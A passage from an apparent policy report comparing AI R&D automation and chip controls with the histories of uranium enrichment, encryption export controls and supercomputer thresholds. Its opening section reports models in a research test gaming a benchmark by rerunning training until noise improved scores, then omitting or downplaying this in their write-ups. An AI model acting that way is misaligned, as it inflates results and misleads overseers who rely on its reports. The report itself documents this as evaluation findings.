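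None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a new method. Most adjusted or combined published ones. The human experts did not produce a new method either, so the result is better explained by the limits of 40 hours on one chip than by a difference between people and models.

### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a method for the later stages of training. The new method was meant to match a recent one developed by humans, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither of the two models had seen the paper that introduced the human method. Each got 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

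On a generous reading, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but only 15% after accounting for how much its method slowed training. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation gave a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Fable 5's write-up barely mentioned the reruns, and Sol's left them out.

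Newer models had probably learned about the human method during training but still did not match its score. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding it. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to build it, but gave up after several failed experiments. Lack of ideas was therefore only part of the difficulty.

### Why the results differ

| Source | What the agents had to do | Compared with | Best result |
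|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tasks of 2–4 hours set by researchers | Finishing without help | 46% success |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Choose experiments for a given problem | Best expert with equal computing | 2.3 times as efficient |
| Owen and Bye | Invent a training method | A successful published method | 15% of its gain |

Newer models explain some of the difference between the last two results, but probably not most of it. Fable 5.1 scored about 1.7 in TasteVal, above the experts, yet in Epoch AI's test it failed to reproduce a method it already knew. Using a separate coding agent doesn't seem to matter either. When Jaffe and Sherburn had one model both choose the experiments and write the code, its multiplier barely changed, from 0.84 to 0.80.

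The type of feedback probably matters more. TasteVal's problems have a clear score that usually takes less than ten minutes to calculate. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, one model's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few problems the drop could be chance. The models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from random variation. A hidden test set reduced the effect of this weakness in TasteVal, but the models exploited random variation in Epoch AI's test.

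The comparison also favors humans, because Epoch AI chose a human method that had worked well enough to publish. Most human attempts to invent a method probably fail too. A fairer test would give several human teams the same 3,000 hours and the same starting point. Epoch AI has tested only one invention so far.

None of these tests covers choosing which problem to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closest, by having models judge pairs of AI safety research proposals. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing.

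### From people to compute

As agents take over the human part of research, experiments take up a larger share of the total time. If a project needs six weeks of human work and then four weeks of experiments, and agents cut the human work to two weeks, experiments go from 40% of the project's time to two-thirds.

| | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 10 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Saved by halving the human work | 3 weeks (30%) | 1 week (17%) |
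| Saved by halving the experiment time | 2 weeks (20%) | 2 weeks (33%) |

The developer would gain more from extra researchers before it has agents, but more from extra chips once it has them. OpenAI likewise expects, in its September report, that compute may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. Asked hypothetically in the November study, the median researcher would have given up either 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its staff to keep the agents, according to EconoTimes. If researchers consider those losses equally bad, they already value a percentage point of compute more than a percentage point of staff.

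OpenAI also rarely lacks useful work for its chips. In August 2026, new security rules cut the computing power used for one group of experiments with its Astra model by 59% in a week. Experiments with other models used about 85% of the freed computing power.

Better agents can also relieve the compute shortage, because a researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them. A multiplier of 2.3 would cut the four weeks of experiments to less than two. Jaffe and Sherburn also found that a model that spent more time thinking between experiments was 1.38 times as efficient, though this gain was not statistically significant and the model cost 53% more to run. But thinking uses chips too, and results from a single H100 may not carry over to experiments that need thousands.

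Visa fees and travel bans restrain a developer less if it can replace the missing researchers with agents, but limits on chips still restrain both its research and its training runs. Replacing researchers with agents would hurt China more than the United States, because China educates nearly half of the leading researchers but had only about 9% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. As long as agents are poor at choosing what to work on, developers will still need the few researchers who do this. Each of them can direct far more work than before, so a visa refusal for one may set a developer back more than it used to.

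## Uranium enrichment

In 1945 the United States enriched uranium for its first uranium bomb in some of the largest factories ever built. By the 1970s gas centrifuges could do the same job in a plant small enough to hide. This removed most of the physical barrier to nuclear weapons, so governments had to rely more on treaties, inspections, export controls and political pressure. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, though many more could build them. How well these controls worked matters for AI because some writers want governments to control advanced chips much as they control enriched uranium.

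### Separative work

Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope (variety of atom) that can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Most power reactors need fuel with 3% to 5% uranium-235, and weapons typically use about 90%. The two isotopes are chemically identical, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by their difference in weight, which is just over 1%.

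Gaseous diffusion pushes a uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly more easily. Each barrier separates so little that a French plant needed about 1,400 stages to make reactor fuel, according to *Profile of World Uranium Enrichment Programs* (Laughter, 2007). A centrifuge separates far more in each stage by spinning the gas so that the heavier molecules collect near the wall.

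Engineers measure an enrichment task in units of separative work. A fair measure has to give a machine the same rating whatever mixture it receives, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Separation Theory* explains. The physicist Paul Dirac found one in 1941 by giving each kilogram of uranium a value that depends on x, its share of uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

The value is zero for an even mixture and rises as the uranium gets closer to either pure isotope. The waste therefore has a value too, because taking uranium-235 out of it is also separation. The work is the value that the plant adds:

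separative work = value of product + value of waste − value of feed

Suppose a plant makes 25 kg of uranium enriched to 90% uranium-235, close to the amount the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats as enough for one bomb, and its waste contains 0.3% uranium-235.

| Material | Mass (kg) | Uranium-235 | Value per kg | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium fed in | 5,456 | 0.711% | 4.869 | 26,566 |
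| Product | 25 | 90% | 1.758 | 44 |
| Waste | 5,431 | 0.3% | 5.771 | 31,345 |

Producing the 25 kg takes 44 + 31,345 − 26,566 = 4,823 separative work units. Citizendium's *Separative Work Units (SWUs)* gives the electricity needed per unit as 2,400 kWh or slightly more by diffusion and 50 kWh by centrifuge. The total is about 12 GWh by diffusion or 0.24 GWh by centrifuge. Spread evenly over a year, that is 1.3 MW for diffusion or 28 kW for centrifuges, and 28 kW would run about 16 H100 chips.

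### Cost, size and detection

At $70 per megawatt-hour, the electricity for one unit of separative work costs $168 by diffusion and $3.50 by centrifuge. The average price of enrichment in 2023 was about $107 per unit, so a diffusion plant would have lost money on electricity alone. Companies had a commercial reason to switch, and the last large diffusion plant closed in 2013.

Plants also became much smaller. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes a comparison by R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT. The wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, covered 44 acres, employed about 12,000 people at its peak and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a few engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant able to make one bomb's worth of uranium a year. Such a plant would fit in a school cafeteria and might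 have cost as little as $20 million in 2014, which is 1/2,500 of the cost of a 1 GW AI campus.

Large plants are easier to find. In a comment on his article *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012), the historian Alex Wellerstein recounts how a magazine photograph of a Soviet electrical station led the CIA to a hidden diffusion plant, after it worked out that a great deal of power was going somewhere unknown. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) gives a figure of about 10,000 watts per square metre for diffusion plants. A centrifuge plant uses about 160, roughly the same as a typical food business, so neither its heat nor its electricity use stands out.

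Even an openly operated enrichment plant is a proliferation risk, because the same machines can make reactor fuel and weapons material. Wood and colleagues note that a plant built to fuel one commercial reactor could make enough material for dozens of bombs a year.

### How the centrifuge spread

Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia separated isotopes with a centrifuge in 1934, and the Manhattan Project, the wartime US bomb programme, at first preferred his method to diffusion. But his machines kept breaking down, and the project dropped them in 1944. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian scientist, and his colleagues solved the problem while they were prisoners in the Soviet Union. According to Kemp's research, which Wellerstein summarises, the solution needed no special materials and relied mostly on engineering from around 1900. American officials had wrongly assumed that the limits of Beams's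 design applied to centrifuges in general.

Zippe left the Soviet Union in 1956 and rebuilt his centrifuge in Virginia in 1958 and 1959 as unclassified work. Early in 1960 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the US nuclear programme, warned other officials that about 20 countries could build centrifuge plants. Its contractor Union Carbide estimated that an industrial country such as Sweden could make weapons material in about five years, and that a country with little industry could do so in about eight with help.

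Declassified documents in Burr's *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (2015) show that John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, tried to make centrifuge technology secret. He doubted that this could succeed but thought it "worth trying". He also considered selling American reactor fuel so cheaply that other countries would have less reason to enrich their own. SemiAnalysis makes a similar argument for renting chips to Chinese companies.

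General Electric and other American companies wanted to develop the centrifuge openly, and West Germany feared that secrecy would look like a weapons programme. A trade magazine then published details of the confidential talks. Even so, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had all agreed by early 1961 to keep new work secret, though they could do little about the research already in print.

The secrecy lasted about 15 years. In 1971 the three European countries founded Urenco, a joint enrichment company. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for one of its Dutch subcontractors, copied centrifuge designs and took them to Pakistan in 1975. Pakistan had decided in about 1972 to seek a bomb, and India's nuclear test in 1974 made the project more urgent. Khan's organisation bought equipment through secret purchasing networks, and Pakistan tested its first bombs in 1998.

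Khan also became a supplier. Iran received blueprints and parts in 1987, and Libya and North Korea later dealt with his network. Iraq turned down his offer because it suspected a trap, according to Wood and colleagues. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which agreed two months later to dismantle its programme. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004.

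### Treaties, inspections and export controls

| Institution | What prompted it | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force from 1970 | Fear that many countries would build bombs | Members without bombs promise not to build them and accept inspections, in return for civil technology and a promise of disarmament | Allows enrichment for civil use; members can leave |
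| Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1975 | India's test | Exporting countries agree which goods to control and on what terms | Cannot stop a country from making its own |
| Additional Protocol, 1997 | Iraq's secret programme | Gives inspectors wider access | Voluntary |
| UN Resolution 1540, 2004 | Private nuclear smuggling | Requires all countries to control exports and punish private smugglers | Poor countries struggle to enforce it |

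Three of these four responded to an earlier failure. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes the same point about nuclear controls generally, which grew out of decades of crises and never became a single coherent system.

The IAEA's inspectors are meant to detect a violation early enough for other governments to respond, since they cannot physically stop a country from making weapons material. That was feasible with diffusion plants and reactors, which are hard to hide and slow to convert. In the early 1980s, six countries developing centrifuges agreed to let inspectors into the halls where the machines ran, at short notice and a limited number of times. This access helps at declared plants, but inspectors still have to find undeclared ones.

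### Who could enrich and who built bombs

Laughter lists 12 countries that were running enrichment plants in 2007, some of them small pilot plants. Seven had nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India and Pakistan. Brazil, Germany, Iran, Japan and the Netherlands did not. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) examines the history of centrifuges in 20 countries, including past programmes.

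The 1960 American estimate that 20 countries could build centrifuges was therefore about right. But forecasts of how many would build bombs were much too high. In 1963, for example, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have bombs in the 1970s.

| Country | How far it got | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, Sweden | Developed centrifuges | Their own choice |
| Argentina, Brazil | Built enrichment plants | Elected governments, which agreed to inspect each other in 1991 |
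| South Africa | Built six bombs | Its own government, which dismantled them around 1990 |
| Iraq | Tested a centrifuge | War in 1991, then inspectors |
| Libya | Bought parts and designs | Poor organisation, an intercepted shipment and a deal with Britain and the United States |
| Iran | Enriched to 60%, with no known bomb | Sanctions and a 2015 agreement for a time, then bombing in 2025 |
| North Korea, Pakistan | Built bombs | Nothing |

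Export controls alone did not stop any of these programmes, though they probably raised the cost of several.

Bombing reduced Iran's capacity to enrich uranium, but other governments now know less about what remains. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites for 12 days in June 2025 and destroyed or badly damaged most of its enrichment plants. The day before the attack, Iran had declared another plant, at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit on the day the attack began. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where that plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had not let inspectors back into any of the bombed sites, and the United States and three European countries accused it of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran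 at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

### Kemp's argument

Kemp concludes that technology stopped being much of a barrier in the 1970s and 1980s. He and his colleagues studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. He argues that nearly any country could now build a basic 1960s-type centrifuge without foreign help or materials that exporters can control. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says the hard part is running a research programme, which Libya and possibly Iraq failed to do. Most capable countries did not build a bomb because they valued their trade and alliances more, faced no serious threat, or thought nuclear weapons illegitimate. He therefore wants governments to put more effort into addressing the reasons countries seek bombs.

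Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, broadly agrees. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, he draws on Kemp's finding that 13 of the 20 countries built their plants without outside help. He credits the NPT with much of the restraint. By his count, only nine members have ever been suspected of secret nuclear work, and all but Iraq and Syria gave it up well before they had a bomb. This count is hard to reconcile with North Korea, which joined the treaty in 1985, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

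Supply controls may be more effective than Kemp concludes, even on his own evidence. He accepts that they slow a programme down and limit the quality of its centrifuges. Pakistan, Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea, the countries that caused most alarm, all sought or used foreign designs, parts or experts. Some might have managed without this help, but they evidently expected it to save time. A study of centrifuge programmes also tends to miss countries that considered the difficulties and never started.

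Iran's progress gives a rough idea of how much export controls can delay enrichment. Iran received its first centrifuge blueprints in 1987 but did not run its first complete set of linked centrifuges until 2006, 19 years later, and then produced only tiny amounts of low-enriched uranium. Union Carbide had expected a country with little industry to produce weapons material in less than half that time. Export controls explain only part of the delay, since Iran also suspended enrichment for a while under diplomatic pressure and may not always have treated the work as urgent.

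Supply and political choice are also harder to separate than Kemp's argument implies. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) argues that a civil nuclear programme draws attention to any secret weapons work and makes sanctions more damaging. A country that depends on imported fuel and reactors has more to lose by breaking the rules. Export controls can therefore affect whether a government seeks weapons, even when its engineers could get round the controls.

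Kemp is probably right that controls could not have kept the number of nuclear states at nine without political restraint. The controls delayed proliferation, perhaps by a decade or more in some cases, and diplomats sometimes made use of the delay.

### Comparison with chips

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* instead compares chips to centrifuges and data centres to enrichment plants. With both chips and centrifuges, the amount of equipment largely determines how soon its owner can get a dangerous result. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that chips and nuclear material both have civil and military uses, are expensive, come in measurable quantities and depend on a few suppliers.

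Chip manufacture is in some ways a stronger barrier than enrichment. Thirteen countries built enrichment plants without outside help, but no country makes commercial EUV machines entirely from domestic parts. Even ASML depends on German mirrors and American light sources, and China's EUV machine is still a prototype. A basic centrifuge is also still enough for a country that wants a few bombs, but a developer with ten-year-old chips cannot keep up with rivals whose training compute grows fivefold a year.

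Large training runs are also much harder to hide than centrifuges. Meta's Llama 3.1 run drew 27 megawatts for 72 days, or about 47 GWh. That is four times the electricity needed to enrich uranium for one bomb by diffusion and about 200 times what centrifuges need.

Other differences make chips harder to control. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that chips are not radioactive, so border detectors cannot find them. They also have far more civil uses. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports that critics of the comparison stress AI's wide use across the economy and the role of private companies. Hatz argues that such differences can show which nuclear policies would fail for AI. One example is the NPT's bargain, which let countries give up bombs and keep their reactors. Giving up only dangerous AI would be harder, because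 the same chips also run the rest.

The amount of equipment needed for a dangerous result is also less stable in AI than in enrichment. Producing twenty-five kilograms of weapons-grade uranium takes about as much separative work today as it did in 1945, whereas the compute needed for a given AI capability falls as algorithms become more efficient. The centrifuge cut the electricity needed for enrichment 48-fold over roughly two decades. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, it would fall about as much in three and a half years. Chip controls can therefore preserve a lead at the frontier for longer than they can keep any particular capability out of reach.

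A cheaper way to make chips would weaken the controls even more. Nobody has shown a method that could replace EUV for the most advanced chips, but the Manhattan Project dismissed the centrifuge as a dead end. But many alternatives fail. According to Acton in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, the United States spent 27 years and more than $2 billion on enriching uranium with lasers before abandoning the programme in 1999.

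## Export controls on encryption and supercomputers

For most of the 1990s, American companies needed a government licence to export strong encryption software or very powerful computers. Both controls had worked well during the Cold War. By 2001 the United States had dropped most of its limits on encryption and allowed exports to China of computers over 400 times more powerful than the threshold it used to define a supercomputer in 1991. It loosened the encryption controls mainly because of commercial pressure, and the computer controls mainly because buyers could link cheap processors together. Both technologies were easier to copy than a uranium centrifuge, and anyone with a modem could send an encryption program abroad in minutes.

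### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a string of ones and zeros, can read it. After the Second World War, nearly all its users were soldiers, spies and diplomats, so US law treated it as a munition. Diffie and Landau (2005) recount in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* how this classification survived long after banks and computer networks came to need encryption. Diffie helped invent the method that now secures internet commerce, and he and Landau both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker that stood to gain from looser rules.

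The classification mattered because the State Department licensed munitions, while the Commerce Department licensed goods with both civil and military uses. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), which Congress had requested, compares the two systems. The State Department had no deadline for deciding on an application, could ignore the availability of equivalent foreign products and did not have to defend its decision in court. The Commerce Department had to decide within 120 days and had to consider foreign availability.

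The Council concluded that officials wanted to delay the spread of encryption and to learn what companies were developing. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually lose much of their ability to read other countries' messages.

The controls also weakened encryption inside the United States, where no law restricted it. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and a stronger version just for Americans was expensive and awkward to produce because it had to work with the weaker one. Many companies therefore sold the weak version to everyone.

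### The 40-bit limit

In 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, agreed with the software industry on quick export approval for mass-market programs with keys of at most 40 bits. Banks and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies could usually get licences for stronger encryption.

An attacker with no better method tries keys until one works. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit cipher has 2⁴⁰ keys, or about 1.1 trillion. DES, the US government's own standard for unclassified data, used 56 bits, which gave it 65,536 times as many keys (2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion).

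| Key length | Date | Equipment | Time to find the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1992 | One personal computer | About a month |
| 40 bits | January 1997 | About 250 workstations at Berkeley | 3.5 hours |
| 56 bits | June 1997 | Thousands of volunteers' computers | 96 days |
| 56 bits | July 1998 | One purpose-built machine | 56 hours |
| 56 bits | January 1999 | The same machine and about 100,000 computers | 22 hours |

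The 1992 computer would have needed more than 5,000 years to try every 56-bit key. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built the 1998 machine for less than $250,000. It tested about 90 billion keys a second and could have tried every 40-bit key in 12 seconds.

Encryption limited to 40-bit keys could not protect a business plan for longer than a month, but it could still hinder the NSA's interception. Diffie and Landau explain that interception equipment must select messages for recording within a fraction of a second. If even a few per cent of the world's traffic used weak encryption, the agency would have had to store far more messages than it could sort.

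A higher limit on key length would not have been a stable compromise either. Encrypting with a 128-bit key takes the user almost no extra computation, but the 1998 machine would have needed about 10²⁰ years to try every possible key of that length. By the time the government accepted 56-bit keys, customers abroad wanted 128-bit keys.

### From PGP to the rule of January 2000

Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free email encryption program, PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), in 1991. Its keys were far longer than the export rules allowed, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. A federal grand jury investigated him but dropped the case in 1996 without explanation. MIT Press had by then published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan. The government did not challenge the book but still claimed control over the same code in electronic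 form. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned a later version from exported books and produced a working program without breaking the export rules.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged that distinction in court. He wanted to publish an encryption method he had devised online and argued that the licence requirement violated his right to free speech. A district court ruled for him in 1996, and a panel of the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals agreed in May 1999. The appeals court then withdrew the opinion so that more of its judges could rehear the case. The rehearing never took place, because the government changed its rules and persuaded the court that the dispute was moot.

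The government had tried to find a replacement for the limit on key length. In 1993 it proposed Clipper, an 80-bit system in which federal agencies would hold copies of the keys, but hardly anyone bought it. In late 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department. The State Department's licensing staff moved too, so exporters expected little to change. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", which would also give the authorities access to keys. The administration largely gave up on that condition in 1998, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

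Industry turned to Congress. The SAFE bill, which would have freed most encryption exports, passed all five House committees that dealt with it in 1999. On 16 September, as the bill headed for a vote of the full House, Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would change the rules itself, which let it keep control of the details. Gore was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support.

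The new rules took effect in January 2000. Companies could export encryption of any strength to private customers in almost every country, usually after a single technical review, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000). They could also sell "retail" products to foreign governments. In June 2000, the European Union dropped controls on exports to its members and close partners, and the United States matched the change within weeks.

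### Why the encryption controls ended

Court challenges threatened the controls but did not end them. Bernstein's victory in the appeals court covered source code, but companies such as Microsoft sold finished programs and kept their source code secret. The ruling also applied only in the western states, and a federal judge in Ohio had ruled the other way in 1998. A final defeat for the government would still have seriously damaged the controls, because anyone abroad could have turned published code into a working program. Diffie and Landau say the government was delighted to avoid a Supreme Court ruling.

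Foreign encryption products were plentiful well before the controls ended. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) counted 805 from 35 countries, at least 167 of which used ciphers stronger than DES. An industry group campaigning against the controls helped pay for the survey, which counted products rather than sales. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA had found that American software still dominated world markets and that some foreign products were weaker than advertised. In *International Cryptography*, Schneier (1999) complains that officials first denied that foreign products existed and then, when surveys found hundreds, argued that they were no good.

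An earlier count had found 656 foreign encryption products in December 1997, but the controls lasted another two years. Foreign availability alone was not enough to end them, and it mattered more once American companies began losing business because of it. Brokat, a German start-up, offered banks stronger encryption than Netscape's or Microsoft's exported browsers did, and within about four years it had half of the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in no more than 10% of Brokat's revenue, so American firms were losing sales of whole banking systems because one small component was too weak.

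Commerce was therefore probably the main cause. The internet turned encryption from a specialist product into something every online shop needed, and companies with a lot of money at stake lobbied a Congress that was ready to act. The administration gave in just before a House vote, which fits this explanation. Government agencies also had their own reasons to want a change. The armed forces hoped to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, which would be secure enough only if companies could sell the same version abroad.

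The controls had lasted so long because a few American companies supplied most of the world's software. The government could set the strength of encryption abroad by regulating those companies. Open-source software made this less effective because anyone can copy and alter it. If an American group published an operating system without encryption, foreign programmers could add encryption themselves.

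### Supercomputer thresholds

The United States controlled supercomputers because they helped countries design nuclear weapons, break codes and track submarines. In 1984 it agreed with Japan, its only serious competitor, to coordinate exports of the ten or so fastest machines. Computers improved too quickly for a list of specific machines to stay current, so in 1991 the two governments switched to a performance threshold.

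Export controls on supercomputers measured performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops), adjusted for the length of the numbers the computer handled. Today's limits on AI chips use a similar adjustment. In the table, the figures for 1991 and 1994 are the level at which a machine counted as a supercomputer and needed special safeguards. The figures from 1996 to 2003 are the performance of the most powerful computer that a civilian buyer in China or Russia could get without a licence.

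| Date | Threshold (Mtops) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | – |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7-fold |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7-fold |
| August 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8-fold |
| October 2000 | 28,000 | 2.3-fold |
| March 2001 | 85,000 | 3-fold |
| By December 2003 | 190,000 | 2.2-fold |
| April 2006 | 0.75 "weighted teraflops" | New measure |

The limit rose nearly a thousandfold in twelve and a half years, doubling about every 15 months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) applied the 190,000 limit to all countries except those under embargo or sanctions.

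Each increase took a good deal of argument. Congress worried that the administration was moving too fast, and from 1998 it required the president to submit a report before raising the level for countries such as China. The new level could not take effect until 180 days after the report, a wait that Congress eventually cut to 60 days.

### A defensible threshold

The 1996 increase relied heavily on a Stanford study that the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) argued that a supercomputer control makes sense only if some important military tasks require such computers, hostile countries could carry out those tasks if they had the computers, and governments can stop those countries from getting them.

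These conditions set a lower and an upper limit on any sensible threshold. The lower limit is the performance of the most powerful computer that a hostile country can already get, either by making it or by buying a Western model that nobody can keep track of. A threshold below that burdens exporters without benefit. The upper limit is the least computing power needed for any feared use that requires more than the lower limit. A threshold above that allows exports the control is meant to stop.

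To find the floor, Goodman and colleagues looked at how easily sellers would lose track of a machine. They considered its size, age and price, how many existed, whether dealers sold it and whether the owner could upgrade it. Silicon Graphics' Challenge computers were hard to track by nearly every measure. Several thousand were in use, many sold through dealers, and a customer could buy a small one below the threshold and add processors later, up to 36. The researchers assumed that such models became uncontrollable two years after their release, once a second-hand market had developed.

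On that basis they put the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops in mid-1995. They then asked engineers and military users for the smallest computer that could do each job. One group of uses began at about 7,000 Mtops and included sensors for detecting submarines and processing some radar images. Another began at about 10,000 and included military weather forecasting. A threshold between 5,000 and 7,000 was therefore defensible in 1995, but they expected the floor to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before 2000. Better software would also lower the ceiling, because the same job would need less computing. They recommended a review every year.

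The government set the limit for civilian buyers in China and Russia at 7,000, the top of the defensible range, but required licences for military buyers from 2,000. That was well below the bottom of that range, and officials could not explain the figure to the GAO, Congress's audit office, according to its report *Export Controls* (1998).

GAO's auditors were even more critical of the study, saying it offered no hard evidence that exports of computers of 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops could not be controlled and had not examined what hostile countries could do with them. They also found that foreign manufacturers sold hardly any machines above 2,000 Mtops to countries such as China, and that Japan, Germany and Britain had controls similar to America's.

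The auditors were right that the floor was partly a matter of judgment. But their evidence on foreign manufacturers does not refute the floor, because Goodman and colleagues were mostly worried about American machines passing through dealers and second-hand sales. The auditors found no evidence of buyers secretly upgrading exported computers, but they reported one serious failure after the 1996 change, the illegal sale of 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

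### Clusters of ordinary processors

Goodman and colleagues warned that the control would fail if the industry switched from making special supercomputers to assembling powerful machines from parts that anyone could buy. India had already done this. In 1986 it got an American Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting, under safeguards that kept most of its scientists from using it. Indian engineers then built the Param 8600 from 64 sets of commercially available processors. By 1992 it had a peak speed of 1.5 billion operations a second, nine times that of the Cray-1, the leading supercomputer of the late 1970s. Customers in Russia, Germany and Britain also bought Param machines.

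Clusters took this further by connecting whole workstations or PCs over a network. Free software divided a problem into parts, sent each part to a different computer and combined the results. Governments could not control the export of such a system, since every piece was on general sale.

In 1995 clusters were still poor substitutes for supercomputers for many purposes, because their connections were 10 to 100 times worse in both bandwidth and latency. This hardly mattered for problems with independent parts, as in many kinds of image analysis, but it mattered a great deal in weather forecasting, where the calculation for each part of the map constantly depends on results from its neighbours. Goodman and colleagues therefore left clusters out of their calculation of the floor, though they called for more research on them. Their 1998 follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security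 Applications, and Export Control Policy*, found that controls were still viable but much weaker, because few uses still met all three conditions.

By 2006 Chinese clusters were on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers, and the US government cited them as a reason for rewriting its rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced Mtops with a measure that favoured ordinary machines:

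adjusted performance = weight × trillions of 64-bit operations per second

The export rules multiplied a computer's speed by 0.9 if it used vector processors, the specialised chips in traditional supercomputers, and by 0.3 if it used any other kind. The limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations a second, so a vector machine needed a licence above about 0.8 trillion actual operations a second, while a cluster of ordinary processors could reach 2.5 trillion without one. A single H100 chip now performs about 34 trillion operations a second.

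### Controls that survived

The 2006 rule still required licences for the most powerful specialised machines, which only a few companies could make. Vendors installed and serviced most of these themselves, so they knew where the machines were.

The United States continued to review many encryption products in advance and to require reports on exports and licences for some sales to foreign governments and armed forces, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). Equipment for protecting national communications networks did not count as retail, so it stayed under tighter control. Those networks were the main target of American interception, so the government had kept much of the control its intelligence agencies cared about most, even though it no longer controlled what individuals and small companies used. After the attacks of 11 September 2001,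 Senator Judd Gregg called for new limits on encryption, but neither the Bush administration nor his colleagues supported him, and he soon gave up.

### The value of delay

The best defence of a temporary control is that an opponent is worse off getting a technology years late, at greater cost and without the maker's help. Goodman and colleagues make this case for the Cold War controls on computers, which they call effective "beyond reasonable expectations". They knew of few cases in which a hostile country had secretly obtained and used a Western supercomputer. The most powerful series-produced Soviet computer, the Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, performed 94 million operations a second, while the Cray-1 had reached 160 million in 1976. Much of that gap was due to the weak Soviet chip industry, but the controls kept Moscow from making up for that weakness with imports.

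By the 1990s the same kind of control bought much less time. If the computing power that anyone can get doubles at a steady rate, then:

delay = doubling time × log₂(computing the use needs ÷ computing anyone can get)

The floor that Goodman and colleagues calculated was doubling about every two years. Starting from the 1995 floor of 4,500 Mtops, a control could keep a use that needed 10,000 Mtops out of reach for a little over two years, and one that needed 100,000 Mtops for about nine. A use that needs ten times the computing power is delayed by less than seven additional years, and better software shortens the delay in every case.

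The delay caused by the encryption controls is harder to estimate. Diffie and Landau judge that the controls prevented widespread use for 40 of their 50 years, but few civilians wanted encryption for most of that period. Encryption did not spread suddenly after the controls were removed either, and encrypted pages reached half of all pages loaded in Firefox only in early 2017. Cost, technical difficulty and lack of interest evidently held encryption back too, so the controls probably caused only part of the delay in the 1990s.

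The two controls also harmed different groups. Limits on supercomputers cost a few manufacturers some sales, while limits on encryption left ordinary users, including Americans, with weaker protection. Some of that weakness lasted longer than the rules. So that they could export their web software, programmers had built in support for 512-bit public keys, a separate type of key that the 1992 agreement also limited. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted these keys and that attackers could trick browsers into using them.

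## Gene-splicing rules and reactor licensing

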